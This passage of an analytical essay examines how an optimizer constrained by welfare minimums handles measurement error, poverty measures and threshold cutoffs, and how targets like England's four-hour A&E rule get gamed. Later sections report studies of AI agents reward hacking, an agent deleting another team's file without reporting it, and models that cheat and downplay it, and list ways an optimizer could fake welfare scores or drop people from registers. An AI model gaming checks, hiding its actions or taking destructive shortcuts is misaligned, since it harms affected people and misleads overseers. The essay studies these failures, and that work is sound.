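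For 95% of these people to pass all ten tests, each test would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Fewer people fail when the errors tend to affect the same people. If one careless interviewer causes most of the errors, for instance, the share who pass could be anywhere between 60% and 95%.

The designer could allow one failure, which raises the share who pass from 60% to 91%. But then someone who has none of one good can still pass if her other nine tests are correct, which happens 63% of the time. It seems better to repeat any test that a person fails. With an independent second try, 97.5% of the people who have enough would pass everything. But people who don't have enough also get a second try, and if a test wrongly passes them 5% of the time, two tries raise this to almost 10%. Repeating a test also helps little when the error is likely to recur, as when an interviewer asks the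 same parent for the same child's age.

Notten and Kaplan (2022), in *An Empirical Validation Method for Narrowing the Range of Poverty Thresholds*, start from the same trade-off. Any threshold wrongly counts some people as poor and others as not poor, and moving it reduces one error only by increasing the other. They use additional survey answers to estimate who is misclassified, then look at how the mix of errors changes as the threshold gets stricter. For a Canadian measure that counts the necessities a person can't afford, their method favored a cutoff of two items, and it favored the same cutoff in 91% of 1,000 resampled datasets.

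### How search finds false passes

An optimizer measures many options and chooses one because it measured above the threshold, so it is more likely to choose an option whose measurement was too high. A survey differs because people's circumstances don't depend on how the measurement turns out.

In one example, the health threshold is 50 and 20 options are all truly worth 45. Measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of measurements are within 5 units of the truth, and about 16% are at least 5 units too high and reach the threshold. The probability that all 20 options fail is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so there is a 97% chance that at least one option appears to meet the minimum although none does.

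*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) gives this problem its name. Anyone who chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold will systematically overvalue it. In the example, the options that pass have an average measured score of about 52.6, which is 7.6 units too high. The better-known optimizer's curse affects people who choose the option with the highest estimate. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, when all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. The highest of the 20 measurements in the example would average about 54, so accepting any option that passes is only slightly safer than choosing the one with the highest score.

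The risk depends on how rare good options are. Suppose one of the 20 is truly worth 55 and the other 19 are worth 45. On average, three of the bad options pass, and the good one passes 84% of the time. An optimizer that picks at random among the options that pass will choose a bad one about 74% of the time.

### A safety margin and its price

The obvious remedy is to require a measured score above the threshold, much as engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. The table shows the effect in the same example.

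| Measured score required | An option truly worth 45 passes | At least one of 20 such options passes | An option truly worth 55 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 97% | 84% |
| 55 | 2% | 37% | 50% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 3% | 16% |

Requiring a measured 60 almost eliminates false passes, but it also rejects an option worth 55 five times out of six, although 55 is comfortably above the real threshold. An option has to be truly worth about 68 to pass 95% of the time. Options that meet the real threshold are rejected even more often when several goods must pass. Outcome B in the first worked example has 60 units of each of four goods. If the errors are independent, it passes all four tests 91% of the time without a margin, but only one time in sixteen if each good needs a measured 60. The optimizer then has to give people much more than enough, or it has no acceptable option. This makes Widerquist's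 objection more serious, because every unit of margin uses resources that could have gone to something else.

The margin also has to grow with the number of options. With 1,000 options truly worth 45, at least one is measured at 60 or more about 74% of the time, and the designer would have to require 65 to bring this back down to 3%. That is a modest increase for fifty times as many options, but it assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve. In practice, very large errors are often more common than a bell curve predicts, and the margin would then need to be wider.

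Better measurement, where available, is a less wasteful remedy. Averaging four independent measurements of each option halves the standard deviation to 2.5. With the original 20 options, requiring an average of 52.5 then gives the same 3% chance of a false pass as requiring 60 on a single measurement. An option truly worth 55 now passes 84% of the time instead of 16%.

The designer could also take a fresh measurement of the option the optimizer chooses. If the optimizer can submit only one of the 20 options truly worth 45, the chance that this option passes both times is about 15%. If it can keep submitting options until one passes, the chance that one passes both times rises to 40%. Someone therefore has to limit the number of attempts, or the optimizer can keep searching for an option that happens to pass both tests.

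### Errors that a margin doesn't fix

Margins and repeated measurements help with random errors, which make some measurements too high and others too low. They help much less when the data describe the wrong person, time or thing.

The poverty index assigns everyone in a household the same status, which hides differences between them, as OPHI (2024) acknowledges. A household passes the schooling indicator if one member has completed six years of school, so a woman who never went to school counts as having enough if she lives with a brother who completed six years. A household also passes on nutrition if nobody in it is eligible for measurement. Counting missing data as a pass may be reasonable for national statistics, but an optimizer constrained by these thresholds should check whether they have been met when data are missing.

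Survey data can also be out of date. The 2025 index still relied on a 2014 survey for China, which couldn't show whether anyone there had enough food this month. Ura and colleagues rejected most questions about short recent periods, such as illness in the past two weeks. The answers can be accurate on average, but a healthy person may have had a cold, and a chronically ill person may have had two good weeks. Averages are enough for a government to estimate how many people are ill, but checking a minimum for each person requires accurate data about each person, and a sample survey leaves most people out.

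Two reasonable proxies can also identify different people. In *Material Deprivation*, Notten and Kaplan (2021) used a Canadian survey about 17 necessities and counted people as materially deprived if they couldn't afford two or more. By that measure, 18.6% of Canadians were deprived. Only 43% of them also had a low income, and only half of the people with a low income were materially deprived. An optimizer that secured everyone a minimum income could therefore miss many people who still can't afford necessities, perhaps because of debts or high medical costs.

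### Friendship and autonomy

A survey can at least ask about goods like these, as Bhutan's index does. Its indicators include family and community relationships, fundamental rights, and political participation, and each indicator has its own threshold (Alkire, 2022). But the answers are hard to interpret. The number of visits a person receives doesn't show whether the visitors care about her. If an interviewer asks how close she is to her friends, her answer depends on what she means by "close".

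It is probably better to ask about specific kinds of help, for example whether a parent knows someone who would look after her child for a night. Her answer is still only a belief, and if it is wrong, she may not find out until she needs the help.

Autonomy is harder to measure because it depends on what a person could have done. A woman who always agrees with her husband about money may share his views, or she may have learned that disagreeing is pointless. A list of their decisions would look the same in both cases. An interviewer could ask her about the last time they wanted different things and what happened next. If they have never disagreed, there may be no good evidence either way. The optimizer should then record the minimum as unverified, because counting it as met would classify the most thoroughly dominated people as autonomous.

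### People who adapt to having little

Some people who have gone without something for a long time stop wanting it and report that they have enough. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. These reports can be sincere, so the problem arises even if nobody tries to manipulate the answers. The errors all make people seem better off than they are, unlike random errors.

Suppose a person's true level of friendship is 40, but because she has adapted to it, her answers average 55, with a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold of 50, she wrongly passes 84% of the time. Averaging four of her answers raises this to 98%, so measuring more carefully makes the mistake more likely. Requiring a score of 65 would exclude her almost every time, but 84% of the time it would also reject a person whose answers average her true level of 60.

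Objective evidence is more useful than a margin. Ura and colleagues preferred objective indicators where they could find them. Health has plenty, such as blood tests, which don't depend on what the patient has got used to. An optimizer could require both the objective measure and the person's own report to pass, which would also protect people who are in pain despite normal test results. Having two tests for each good would cause more false failures, though.

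For friendship, the best evidence may be what people do when they get a new opportunity. If a village opens a social club and most of the people who said they had enough company start going every week, their earlier answers were probably too favorable. New members may also rate their old lives lower than they did at the time. That is some evidence that they had adapted to having little company, although their new expectations may be distorting the comparison.

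It is hard to reliably tell someone who has adapted to loneliness from a recluse who is happy with one friend. If the minimum applies to opportunities for company, the optimizer may not have to tell them apart, because it can offer both of them company and let them decide. But someone who has been alone for years may refuse the first invitation because she is out of practice or expects to be disappointed. Her refusal is only weak evidence that she has a real opportunity, so the offer should stay open, and someone should find out what makes it hard for her to accept.

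## What goes wrong close to the cutoff?

In the first worked example, a hard constraint rejects outcome D because the person has 45 units of autonomy instead of 50. It would also reject D if she had none, but if she had 50, D would probably become the optimizer's first choice. Five more units could therefore change the decision, even though the first 45 have no effect on it. Economists call this kind of jump a discontinuity, and people who lose a public benefit by earning slightly too much call it a cliff.

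The sharp cutoff does the most harm when there isn't enough for everyone. The optimizer then has to choose whom to help, and the people who need the least help to reach a threshold are those just below it.

### Who should get the last ten units?

Suppose three people have 10, 45 and 48 units of a good, the threshold is 50, and the optimizer has 10 units to give. The headcount rule maximizes the number of people at or above the threshold. Lifting the person at 48 to the threshold takes 2 units and lifting the person at 45 takes 5, so the optimizer lifts both. The rule doesn't specify who gets the remaining 3 units, so the person at 10 ends up with at most 13.

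| Result | People below 50 | Total shortfall | Average squared relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 10, 45 and 48 | 3 | 47 | 0.217 |
| Help the two nearest: 13, 50 and 50 | 1 | 37 | 0.183 |
| Help the worst off: 20, 45 and 48 | 3 | 37 | 0.124 |

Every way of giving out the 10 units reduces the total shortfall by 10, as long as nobody goes past 50, so minimizing that total doesn't determine who gets them. If each shortfall is divided by the threshold and squared before adding, the total is smallest when all 10 units go to the person at 10.

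One formula produces all three rules:

P_α = (1/*n*) × the sum, over everyone below the threshold, of ((*z* − *y*ᵢ)/*z*)^α

Here *z* is the threshold, *y*ᵢ is what person *i* has, *n* is the size of the whole population, and the power α controls how much the depth of a shortfall matters. The person at 10 is 80% short and the person at 45 is 10% short, so the first gap is eight times the second. When α is 0, both people count equally, and the formula gives the share of people below the threshold. When α is 1, the larger gap counts eight times as much, and when α is 2, it counts 64 times as much. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke devised the formula around 1980 while looking for a way to measure food poverty in Kenya, as they recount in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010).

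The formula was partly an answer to Sen's *Poverty* (1976), which sought a measure without the faults of those in use and proposed two tests. A measure of poverty should rise when a poor person loses income, and also when a poor person's income goes to someone richer. The headcount fails both. If the person at 10 drops to 5, the count stays at three. If the 5 units she lost go to the person at 45, the count falls to two, so an optimizer that minimizes the headcount can lower it by taking from the poorest. The total shortfall passes the first test but fails the second, because it stays at 47 after this transfer, while the squared version passes both.

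Sen called the headcount a very crude index but noted that people used it widely. *Person Equivalent Headcount Measures of Poverty* (2015) describes headcounts as by far the most common tools for evaluating poverty, and says they convey something tangible. They can also mislead a government without anyone intending it. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the example of a price increase that helps producers just below the poverty line but hurts people in severe poverty. The headcount would probably fall, so a government that relied on it would be inclined to raise the price.

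Squaring doesn't solve the earlier problem that a death can count as progress. If the person at 10 dies, the average squared shortfall drops from 0.217 to 0.006. Foster and his co-authors describe a correction by Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee. When a poor person dies early, the correction keeps her in the data at her expected income until she would have reached a normal age. They think that income would be very hard to estimate. The designer of an optimizer can avoid that estimate by counting the dead person as having nothing for those years.

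### The case for counting heads

In Frankfurt's best-known example in favor of headcounting, ten patients each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight patients saves those eight. Nearly everyone would choose to save the eight, and the headcount rule favors the same choice. Minimizing the total shortfall doesn't favor either division, because the total is 10 units both ways. The squared rule does worse because it favors equal shares, which leave all ten patients to die. The squared relative shortfalls add up to 0.4 with equal shares and 2 with eight survivors.

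In *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, Cato and Chung (2023) use cases like this against recent versions of sufficientarianism that drop headcounting and favor the worse off below the threshold. But the trouble seems to come from measuring medicine rather than survival. Four units do a patient no more good than none. If the optimizer measures survival, equal shares leave ten people with a complete shortfall and the other plan leaves two, so every version of the formula favors the plan that saves eight. The optimizer therefore needs a model of how medicine affects health, but it doesn't follow that it should count heads.

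Timmer defends headcounting without relying on such cases, starting from an objection by Shields. Shields sets the threshold at 100, a level at which people are very well off. A headcount rule would give one unit to a person at 99 rather than 98 units to a person at 1. Timmer replies that this discredits only headcounting with absolute priority. If having enough is valuable in itself, a person's reaching the threshold is one reason in favor of an outcome, and other reasons can outweigh it. He argues that anyone who denies that reaching the threshold is a reason at all has given up the idea that having enough is valuable in itself.

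That seems right, but it leaves open how strong the reason is. It also doesn't apply to a designer who wants minimums only to protect against outcomes like the electrode case, because she never claimed the threshold had any value of its own.

Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, argue that poverty involves a fixed loss as well as a loss that grows with its depth. They start from Adam Smith's remark that a day laborer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A man who is a penny short of the price, they argue, suffers the full shame. Their measure therefore adds a fixed amount for each person below the threshold.

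In the three-person example, suppose the charge is added to each squared relative shortfall, which is 1 for someone with nothing. If the charge is below 0.048, the optimizer gives all 10 units to the person at 10. If it is above 0.128, the optimizer lifts the two people nearest the threshold to 50. Between these values, it lifts the person at 48 to 50 and gives the remaining 8 units to the person at 10, which many people would find the most reasonable of the three choices. Fields and Bourguignon prove that, within a broad class of measures, only those that jump at the threshold can split a budget this way.

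The charge is hard to choose because no single value gives the attractive answer in both examples. If Frankfurt's optimizer keeps measuring medicine, it saves all eight patients only when the charge exceeds two thirds. At a charge of 0.25, it saves six and divides the remaining 10 units among the four who will die. But a charge above two thirds is more than five times the level at which the optimizer abandons the person at 10. Cato and Chung, who analyze a similar combination of shortfall and headcount, object that the combination assumes what it was supposed to show, because the only way to tell whether the charge is large enough is to check whether it saves the right number of people.

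The linen shirt example is open to the same reply as the medicine example. If the loss is the laborer's shame, a minimum on social standing would account for it, so the rule for income wouldn't need a separate jump.

### Principles that lead to the headcount rule

Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, show exactly which principles commit a person to ranking outcomes by how many people reach the cutoff. They measure well-being from 0 to 1 and use four principles. Two of these, which Chambers and Ye also use, are that more well-being never makes an outcome worse and that people whose situation stays the same don't affect a comparison. The other two are much more demanding.

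According to one of these, there is some level, say 0.5, such that having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it and everyone else at the same higher level, however high. This amounts to absolute priority, since a million people at 0.5 would be better than one at 0.49 and the rest at 1.

Under the remaining principle, if one outcome is better than another, raising someone to 1, the highest level, in the better outcome can't make it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other outcome. This is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose Ann and Bob have 0.9 and 0.3 in one outcome and 0.2 and 0.8 in another, and someone prefers the first because its total is higher. If Ann then rises to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.95 in the second, they still can't switch to preferring the second, although Bob would gain 0.5 and Ann would lose only 0.05.

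Only the headcount rule satisfies all four principles. Alcantud and his co-authors don't claim this vindicates the rule, and they point out that anyone who finds one of the principles unacceptable has a reason to reject it. But they defend the jump at the threshold, noting that other respected rules also have one, including a version of Rawls's principle of favoring the worst off and Sen's poverty index. They also argue that when the threshold is low, counting heads resembles triage, because it may be better that one person lives decently than that everyone has a life hardly worth living.

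Cato and Chung count the jump against any view that has one, and they prove that headcounting always does. Suppose the threshold is 50 and ten people each have exactly 50. By the headcount, that is better than one person at 50 and nine at 0. If each of the ten loses a thousandth of a unit, nobody has enough any more, and the outcome with nine people at 0 becomes better. Cato and Chung also answer Nielsen, who argues that thresholds look abrupt only because philosophers illustrate them with meaningless numbers, when the values behind them can be fully satisfied. A person's autonomy could rise steadily until she has enough resources and then stay level, so it would be fully satisfied without ever having jumped. Satiable goods are a reason to ignore surplus, but clipping each good at its threshold already does that.

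### Schools and benefits

American schools suggest what happens when people try to raise the number who clear a cutoff. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 put great weight on the share of students who scored at or above a "proficient" level, and Texas had a similar system. *Below the Bubble*, a 2005 paper by the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings, describes an urban elementary school in Texas that she studied through interviews and observation. Teachers there sorted students by their chances of passing and gave the extra help to those close to the passing score, whom they called bubble kids, rather than to those who would pass anyway or those they considered hopeless.

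We can't tell from one school how common this is. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for the pattern in Chicago's test scores. They compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, just after the new law had made it count, with those who took it in 2001, when little depended on it, adjusting for students' scores in earlier years. Students in the middle of the range gained noticeably in reading and math. The weakest students didn't gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

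Some other change between 2001 and 2002 might explain the results, but it would have had to help students in the middle without helping those at the bottom. Neal and Schanzenbach also found the same pattern after a separate Chicago reform in 1996. The standards in that reform varied by grade, and the results suggest that teachers focused on the students near whichever standard applied. These teachers had only a rough idea of which students could reach the standard. An optimizer with daily test data could identify them much more precisely.

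People also respond to cutoffs. Suppose a benefit of £80 a week stops completely when a person earns more than £150. At £150 she has £230, and if she earns a pound more she has £151. She would have to earn over £230 to be better off than she was at £150, so many people in her position would sensibly turn down extra hours.

In 2019, Philippe Ruh and Stefan Staubli studied disability insurance in Austria, where recipients lose part of their benefit once their earnings pass a limit. They found large, sharp bunching of earnings at the limit in administrative records. They estimated that recipients were not very responsive to financial incentives in general, so the bunching mostly reflects how much recipients stood to lose by going over.

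An optimizer that withdraws its help at the threshold would create the same incentive. The usual remedy is to withdraw help gradually. If a person's benefit falls by 50p for each extra pound she earns, she is always better off earning more, but she keeps some of the benefit until she earns £310. Resources then go to people who already have enough, which is waste under a strict headcount or shortfall rule.

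### A small chance of falling short

Giving absolute priority to avoiding shortfalls becomes much more restrictive when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving somebody below a threshold, and another has a two-in-a-billion chance but would double everyone's surplus. The optimizer must choose the first plan, and would have to even if the second multiplied the surplus by a million.

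This objection goes further than the earlier one, that meeting the minimums can require large sacrifices. If two plans are certain to meet every minimum, the optimizer can choose between them on other grounds. When outcomes are uncertain, two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk of missing a minimum. The optimizer would keep choosing the slightly safer plan, and its designer's goals above the minimums would almost never affect a decision.

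The standard theory of choice under risk rules this out with an axiom that is also called continuity. Under this axiom, if there are three outcomes, each better than the next, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for sure. Cato and Chung note that Temkin found the axiom implausible when the best outcome is very good and the worst is extremely bad, though other philosophers have found technical flaws in his wider argument. A health of 49.9 is not an extreme outcome, so his doubt gives little support to absolute priority at an ordinary threshold.

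A headcount rule, which maximizes the expected number of people with enough, has a different problem with risk. Suppose the threshold is 50, and one treatment leaves a patient at 49 for certain while another gives her equal chances of 50 and 0. An optimizer following the rule will choose the second because only that treatment can get her to the threshold, even though it raises her expected shortfall from 1 unit to 25. Just above the threshold, the error is too much caution, as with Segall's patient Bob, whose doctors had to turn down a good gamble to keep him above it.

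Small risks can add up if the optimizer is told to ignore any risk below one in a million. If it makes a million independent decisions, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of pushing somebody below a threshold, the chance of at least one such shortfall is about 59%. An optimizer could also split one dangerous plan into many steps, each of them under the limit. The limit suggested earlier, on each person's chance of any shortfall over a year, avoids both problems. It is still a cutoff, since a total risk of 5% passes and 5.1% doesn't, but below it the optimizer is free to consider other things.

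### Softening the edge

A penalty that grows with the shortfall removes the jump at the cutoff, so a one-in-a-billion risk adds almost no penalty. But it also removes the guarantee that every good meets its minimum, and the designer again needs to limit how much surplus counts.

Squaring the shortfall directs help to the worst off, but it barely penalizes the first unit below the threshold. Suppose the optimizer gains one point for every unit of friendship it takes away from somebody at the threshold, and the penalty is a tenth of the squared shortfall. It will stop 5 units below the threshold, where the penalty for taking any more would outweigh the gain. If the penalty is ten times as large, it will stop half a unit below. However large the multiplier, a squared penalty by itself leads to at least a small shortfall wherever the optimizer gains by causing one. A constant penalty of more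 than one point per missing unit would prevent this. Adding the two together seems the best compromise, because the constant part fully penalizes the first missing unit and the squared part gives priority to the person at 10.

Cato and Chung prefer prospect utilitarianism, which adds up welfare along a smooth curve with no jump at the threshold. Below the threshold, each extra unit is worth more the closer a person is to having enough, and above it extra units are worth less and less. This approach saves eight of Frankfurt's patients. But removing the jump doesn't by itself help the people furthest down. The curve works much like the poverty formula with a power of one half, which in the three-person example still lifts the two people nearest the threshold and leaves the third at 13.

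Using several thresholds for the same good can help people far below the cutoff. Alcantud and colleagues describe a rule that first counts the people above a low threshold and uses a higher one to break ties. It uses both because a low threshold alone leaves out most of what happens to people, while a high one alone directs help to the nearly comfortable at the expense of the destitute. With thresholds of 20 and 50, all 10 units go to the person at 10, who just reaches 20. With thresholds of 21 and 50, 10 units can't lift her to the lower threshold, so the two people nearest 50 get the help instead. The extra threshold protects her only if it is low enough for her to reach, and it adds a second point where a small difference can decide who gets help.

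A tolerance band allows small misses. If the band is 5 units wide, D passes. But an optimizer that is maximizing something else will use the whole band whenever that helps, so people will end up at 45. An option that leaves someone at 44.9 will fail, so in practice the designer has lowered the threshold to 45.

The band is more useful if it changes who decides. The optimizer could accept options at 50 or above, reject those below 45, and refer the rest to a person, who could weigh D's 5 missing units of autonomy against everything else it offers. Review takes time, and it would be unworkable if thousands of options a day fell inside the band. The band still has two cutoffs, but each matters less than the original one, because crossing it changes a rejection into a review or a review into an acceptance.

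## How can an optimizer meet every threshold and still leave people badly off?

An optimizer with some other aim will usually give people exactly the minimum, without needing to deceive anyone. Suppose it has 300 units of resource to spend on one person. Each unit buys 2 units of pleasure or 1 unit of health, friendship or autonomy. Each good has a minimum of 50, and the optimizer aims for the largest total. Without the minimums, it would spend everything on pleasure, for a total of 600. With them, it does best by spending 50 units of resource on each of health, friendship and autonomy and the other 150 on pleasure. The person gets 300 units of pleasure and 50 of each other good, for a total of 450.

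Raising the friendship minimum to 51 would move one unit of resource from pleasure to friendship. The person would lose 2 units of pleasure and gain 1 of friendship, so the total would fall by 1. The same is true of health and autonomy, so the optimizer holds all three at exactly 50. These minimums are binding constraints, meaning the chosen option meets them exactly. The minimum on pleasure doesn't bind, because the optimizer would provide far more than 50 anyway.

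In general, a minimum binds if the optimizer could score higher by going below it while still meeting the others. Suppose one plan has 55 units of friendship, and another has only 40 but meets the other minimums and scores higher. Moving slightly from the first plan toward the second would raise the score and keep friendship above the minimum of 50, so the first plan can't be the best one allowed. This reasoning assumes that the optimizer can mix any two plans, and that a mixture scores at least as well as the average of the two. It can fail when there are only a few separate options. If B and D from the first worked example are the only choices, the autonomy minimum excludes D, and the optimizer picks B, which has 60 units of autonomy, more than the minimum.

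If 50 is enough, the person in this example has no complaint, since she has enough of everything and a great deal of pleasure. But whether she is well off depends entirely on 50 being the right number. If people need 60 units of friendship, the optimizer will leave every one of them 10 short. Someone who starts with 80 may even lose 30, if maintaining each unit of friendship takes a unit of resource that could produce 2 units of pleasure. A binding minimum also means that the optimizer gains from anything that lets it record a 50 with fewer resources.

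### Complying in form only

Suppose the friendship score counts messages received, and one unit of resource buys automated messages worth 10 points. The optimizer can then reach the friendship minimum of 50 with 5 units of resource instead of 50, and the person meets every minimum without having any friends. This happens whether or not friendship points above 50 count toward the total. If they do, the optimizer keeps buying messages, because a unit spent on messages adds more points than a unit spent on pleasure. It spends 50 units each on health and autonomy, 25 on pleasure and 175 on messages, for a measured total of 1,900. If the designer counts friendship only up to 50, the optimizer spends 5 units on messages and 195 on pleasure.

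The automated messages take advantage of a poor measure. Other parts of the specification can have gaps too.

| What the optimizer does | Part of the specification it exploits | Example with friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the proxy but not the good | The measure that stands in for the good | Sends automated messages |
| Meets the level only during checks | The times at which the minimum applies | Arranges visits in the week of the survey |
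| Changes people so that they report enough | The reliance on people's own answers | Persuades a lonely man that nobody his age has friends |
| Has fewer people who fall short | The list of people the minimum covers | Drops lonely people from the register |

An optimizer can save almost all the resources needed to meet a threshold by providing the good only when it is measured. If keeping someone's friendship at 50 takes 50 units of resource a year, keeping it there only during the week of the survey takes about one unit.

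Changing people's answers is harder to define as a fault. Therapy that helps a shy man enjoy the company he has will change his answers, and nobody would want to forbid it. Huseby's condition about good reasons separates therapy from manipulation in principle, but an inspector who sees only the answers can't apply it.

At the extreme, an optimizer could reduce the number of people below a threshold by killing them, as Aliman and Kester pointed out. An optimizer that runs a clinic could do something milder, such as turn away patients with complicated needs or delay registering them. The optimizer need not intend to deceive anyone. It compares options by their recorded scores, and the options that improve only the record often require the fewest resources.

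### The four-hour target in English hospitals

The best-studied human example comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the government rated NHS organizations every year on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers of organizations that did badly risked losing their jobs. One target, in effect a minimum for prompt care, was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an accident and emergency department. The reported share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

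Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence that part of this improvement appeared only in the reported figures. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A related target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. These methods exploit when performance is checked, which people are counted and how the measure is defined. Changing patients' opinions would not have helped hospitals meet the four-hour target, because it relied on recorded times.

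Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood found that services aimed to meet this target but not exceed it, much as the optimizer stops at 50 units of friendship. There were strong allegations that some services met the target by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer. In a third of the services, inspectors found signs that someone had "corrected" response times to just under eight minutes.

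A large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. An optimizer with binding minimums has the same reason to take resources from any good for which its designer set no minimum.

Patients also reported longer waits than the official figures showed. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said so. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is hard to explain that way alone. Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the figures and many came from the hospitals the government was rating.

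Other studies of the same target are much more favorable. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 English hospital trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had expected.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, asked whether patients also did better medically. The target applied to every hospital in England, so they had no unaffected group for comparison and used the rush before the deadline instead. More than 10% of patients left the department in the ten minutes before the four-hour deadline, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*. They used data on patients who left well before or after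 the deadline to estimate what waiting times and outcomes would have been without it.

IFS estimates that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average and cut their deaths within 30 days by 14%. The effect was smaller after a year, when the target had lowered these patients' death rate from 9% to 8.7%. IFS estimates that this meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The same data show that some of the compliance was only formal. Hospitals admitted about 12% more of the affected patients, and many of the extra admissions involved so little treatment that Gruber and colleagues regard them as placeholders to meet the time limit. The extra admissions raised costs by about 5% and don't seem to have saved lives. Deaths fell most among the patient groups whose waits fell most, but groups with more of the extra admissions did no better. Deaths fell most for conditions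 in which speed matters, such as sepsis and stroke, and didn't fall for several cancers.

These estimates assume that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to others who would have waited equally long, and that hospitals didn't slow down care for patients who would have left within three hours anyway. Gruber and his co-authors tested both assumptions, for example by checking that the hurried patients were of similar age, and found no serious problem. Separately, *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) uses the complete official data for English departments over two years to show that waits much longer than four hours raise mortality among patients who go on to be admitted.

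Some hospitals gamed the target, but on balance it probably still saved many lives. A likely reason is that prompt treatment is a large part of good stroke care, so many of the easiest ways to shorten the recorded wait also helped patients. No measure of friendship is as good. Hospital staff also wanted their patients to live, whatever the target was, and a designer can't assume that an optimizer will share that concern.

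### AI agents that exploit pass criteria

AI researchers call much the same behavior reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The checks work like thresholds, since anything that passes them counts as good enough.

Some AI agents cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report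 it. Like the eye hospital, the agent met its target by harming people whom the target didn't mention.

The exact figures are uncertain; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. But the gap between the best and worst models is far larger than these uncertainties, which suggests that how developers build and train a system strongly affects its tendency to exploit a pass mark.

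Harder tasks can produce much more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems and audited the record of each attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The pass rate alone would have overstated their ability by more than half.

Asking the system whether it complied doesn't help much. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and found that all five models cheated. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

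A large optimizer may consist of many agents that share their work, and cheating can spread among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see each other's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. An inspector who catches one false friendship score should therefore also remove the method from any record that other agents can read.

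None of these agents had to provide anyone with health or friendship, and most of the tasks involved computers, so a designer can't infer from the results how often an optimizer would fake a welfare minimum. But some current systems exploit a pass mark often and others rarely, which is why a designer should test the particular system before relying on it.

### Making the minimums harder to fake

A designer can stop the minimums from binding by giving some value to amounts above them. Suppose the optimizer maximizes the sum of the square roots of the amounts of the four goods, so that each extra unit of a good counts for less than the one before. At the original conversion rates, it provides 60 units each of health, friendship and autonomy and 240 of pleasure, all above their minimums. But if a unit of resource comes to yield more than 3 units of pleasure, the other three minimums bind again.

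Valuing surplus can also lead an optimizer to spend more on some fakes. If automated messages are again worth 10 points per unit of resource, the square-root optimizer spends about 167 of its 300 units on them, while an optimizer that gets no credit for measured friendship above 50 spends only 5. So this remedy suits goods with reliable measures, such as some aspects of health, but is risky for friendship.

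Faking several measures takes more resources than faking one. If each measure takes 5 units to fake and real friendship takes 50 units to provide, faking no longer saves resources once there are ten measures. But this assumes that each measure needs its own trick. Convincing a friendless man that he has friends might change his survey answers, his mood and what he tells his neighbors all at once. Measures with independent random errors help avoid accidental false passes, but they can still all respond to the same manipulation.

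It also helps to keep some measures out of the constraint and use them only as checks. The patient survey was useful because it could expose a gap in the hospitals' figures. If the government had made the survey the target, hospitals would have had a reason to influence patients' answers. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

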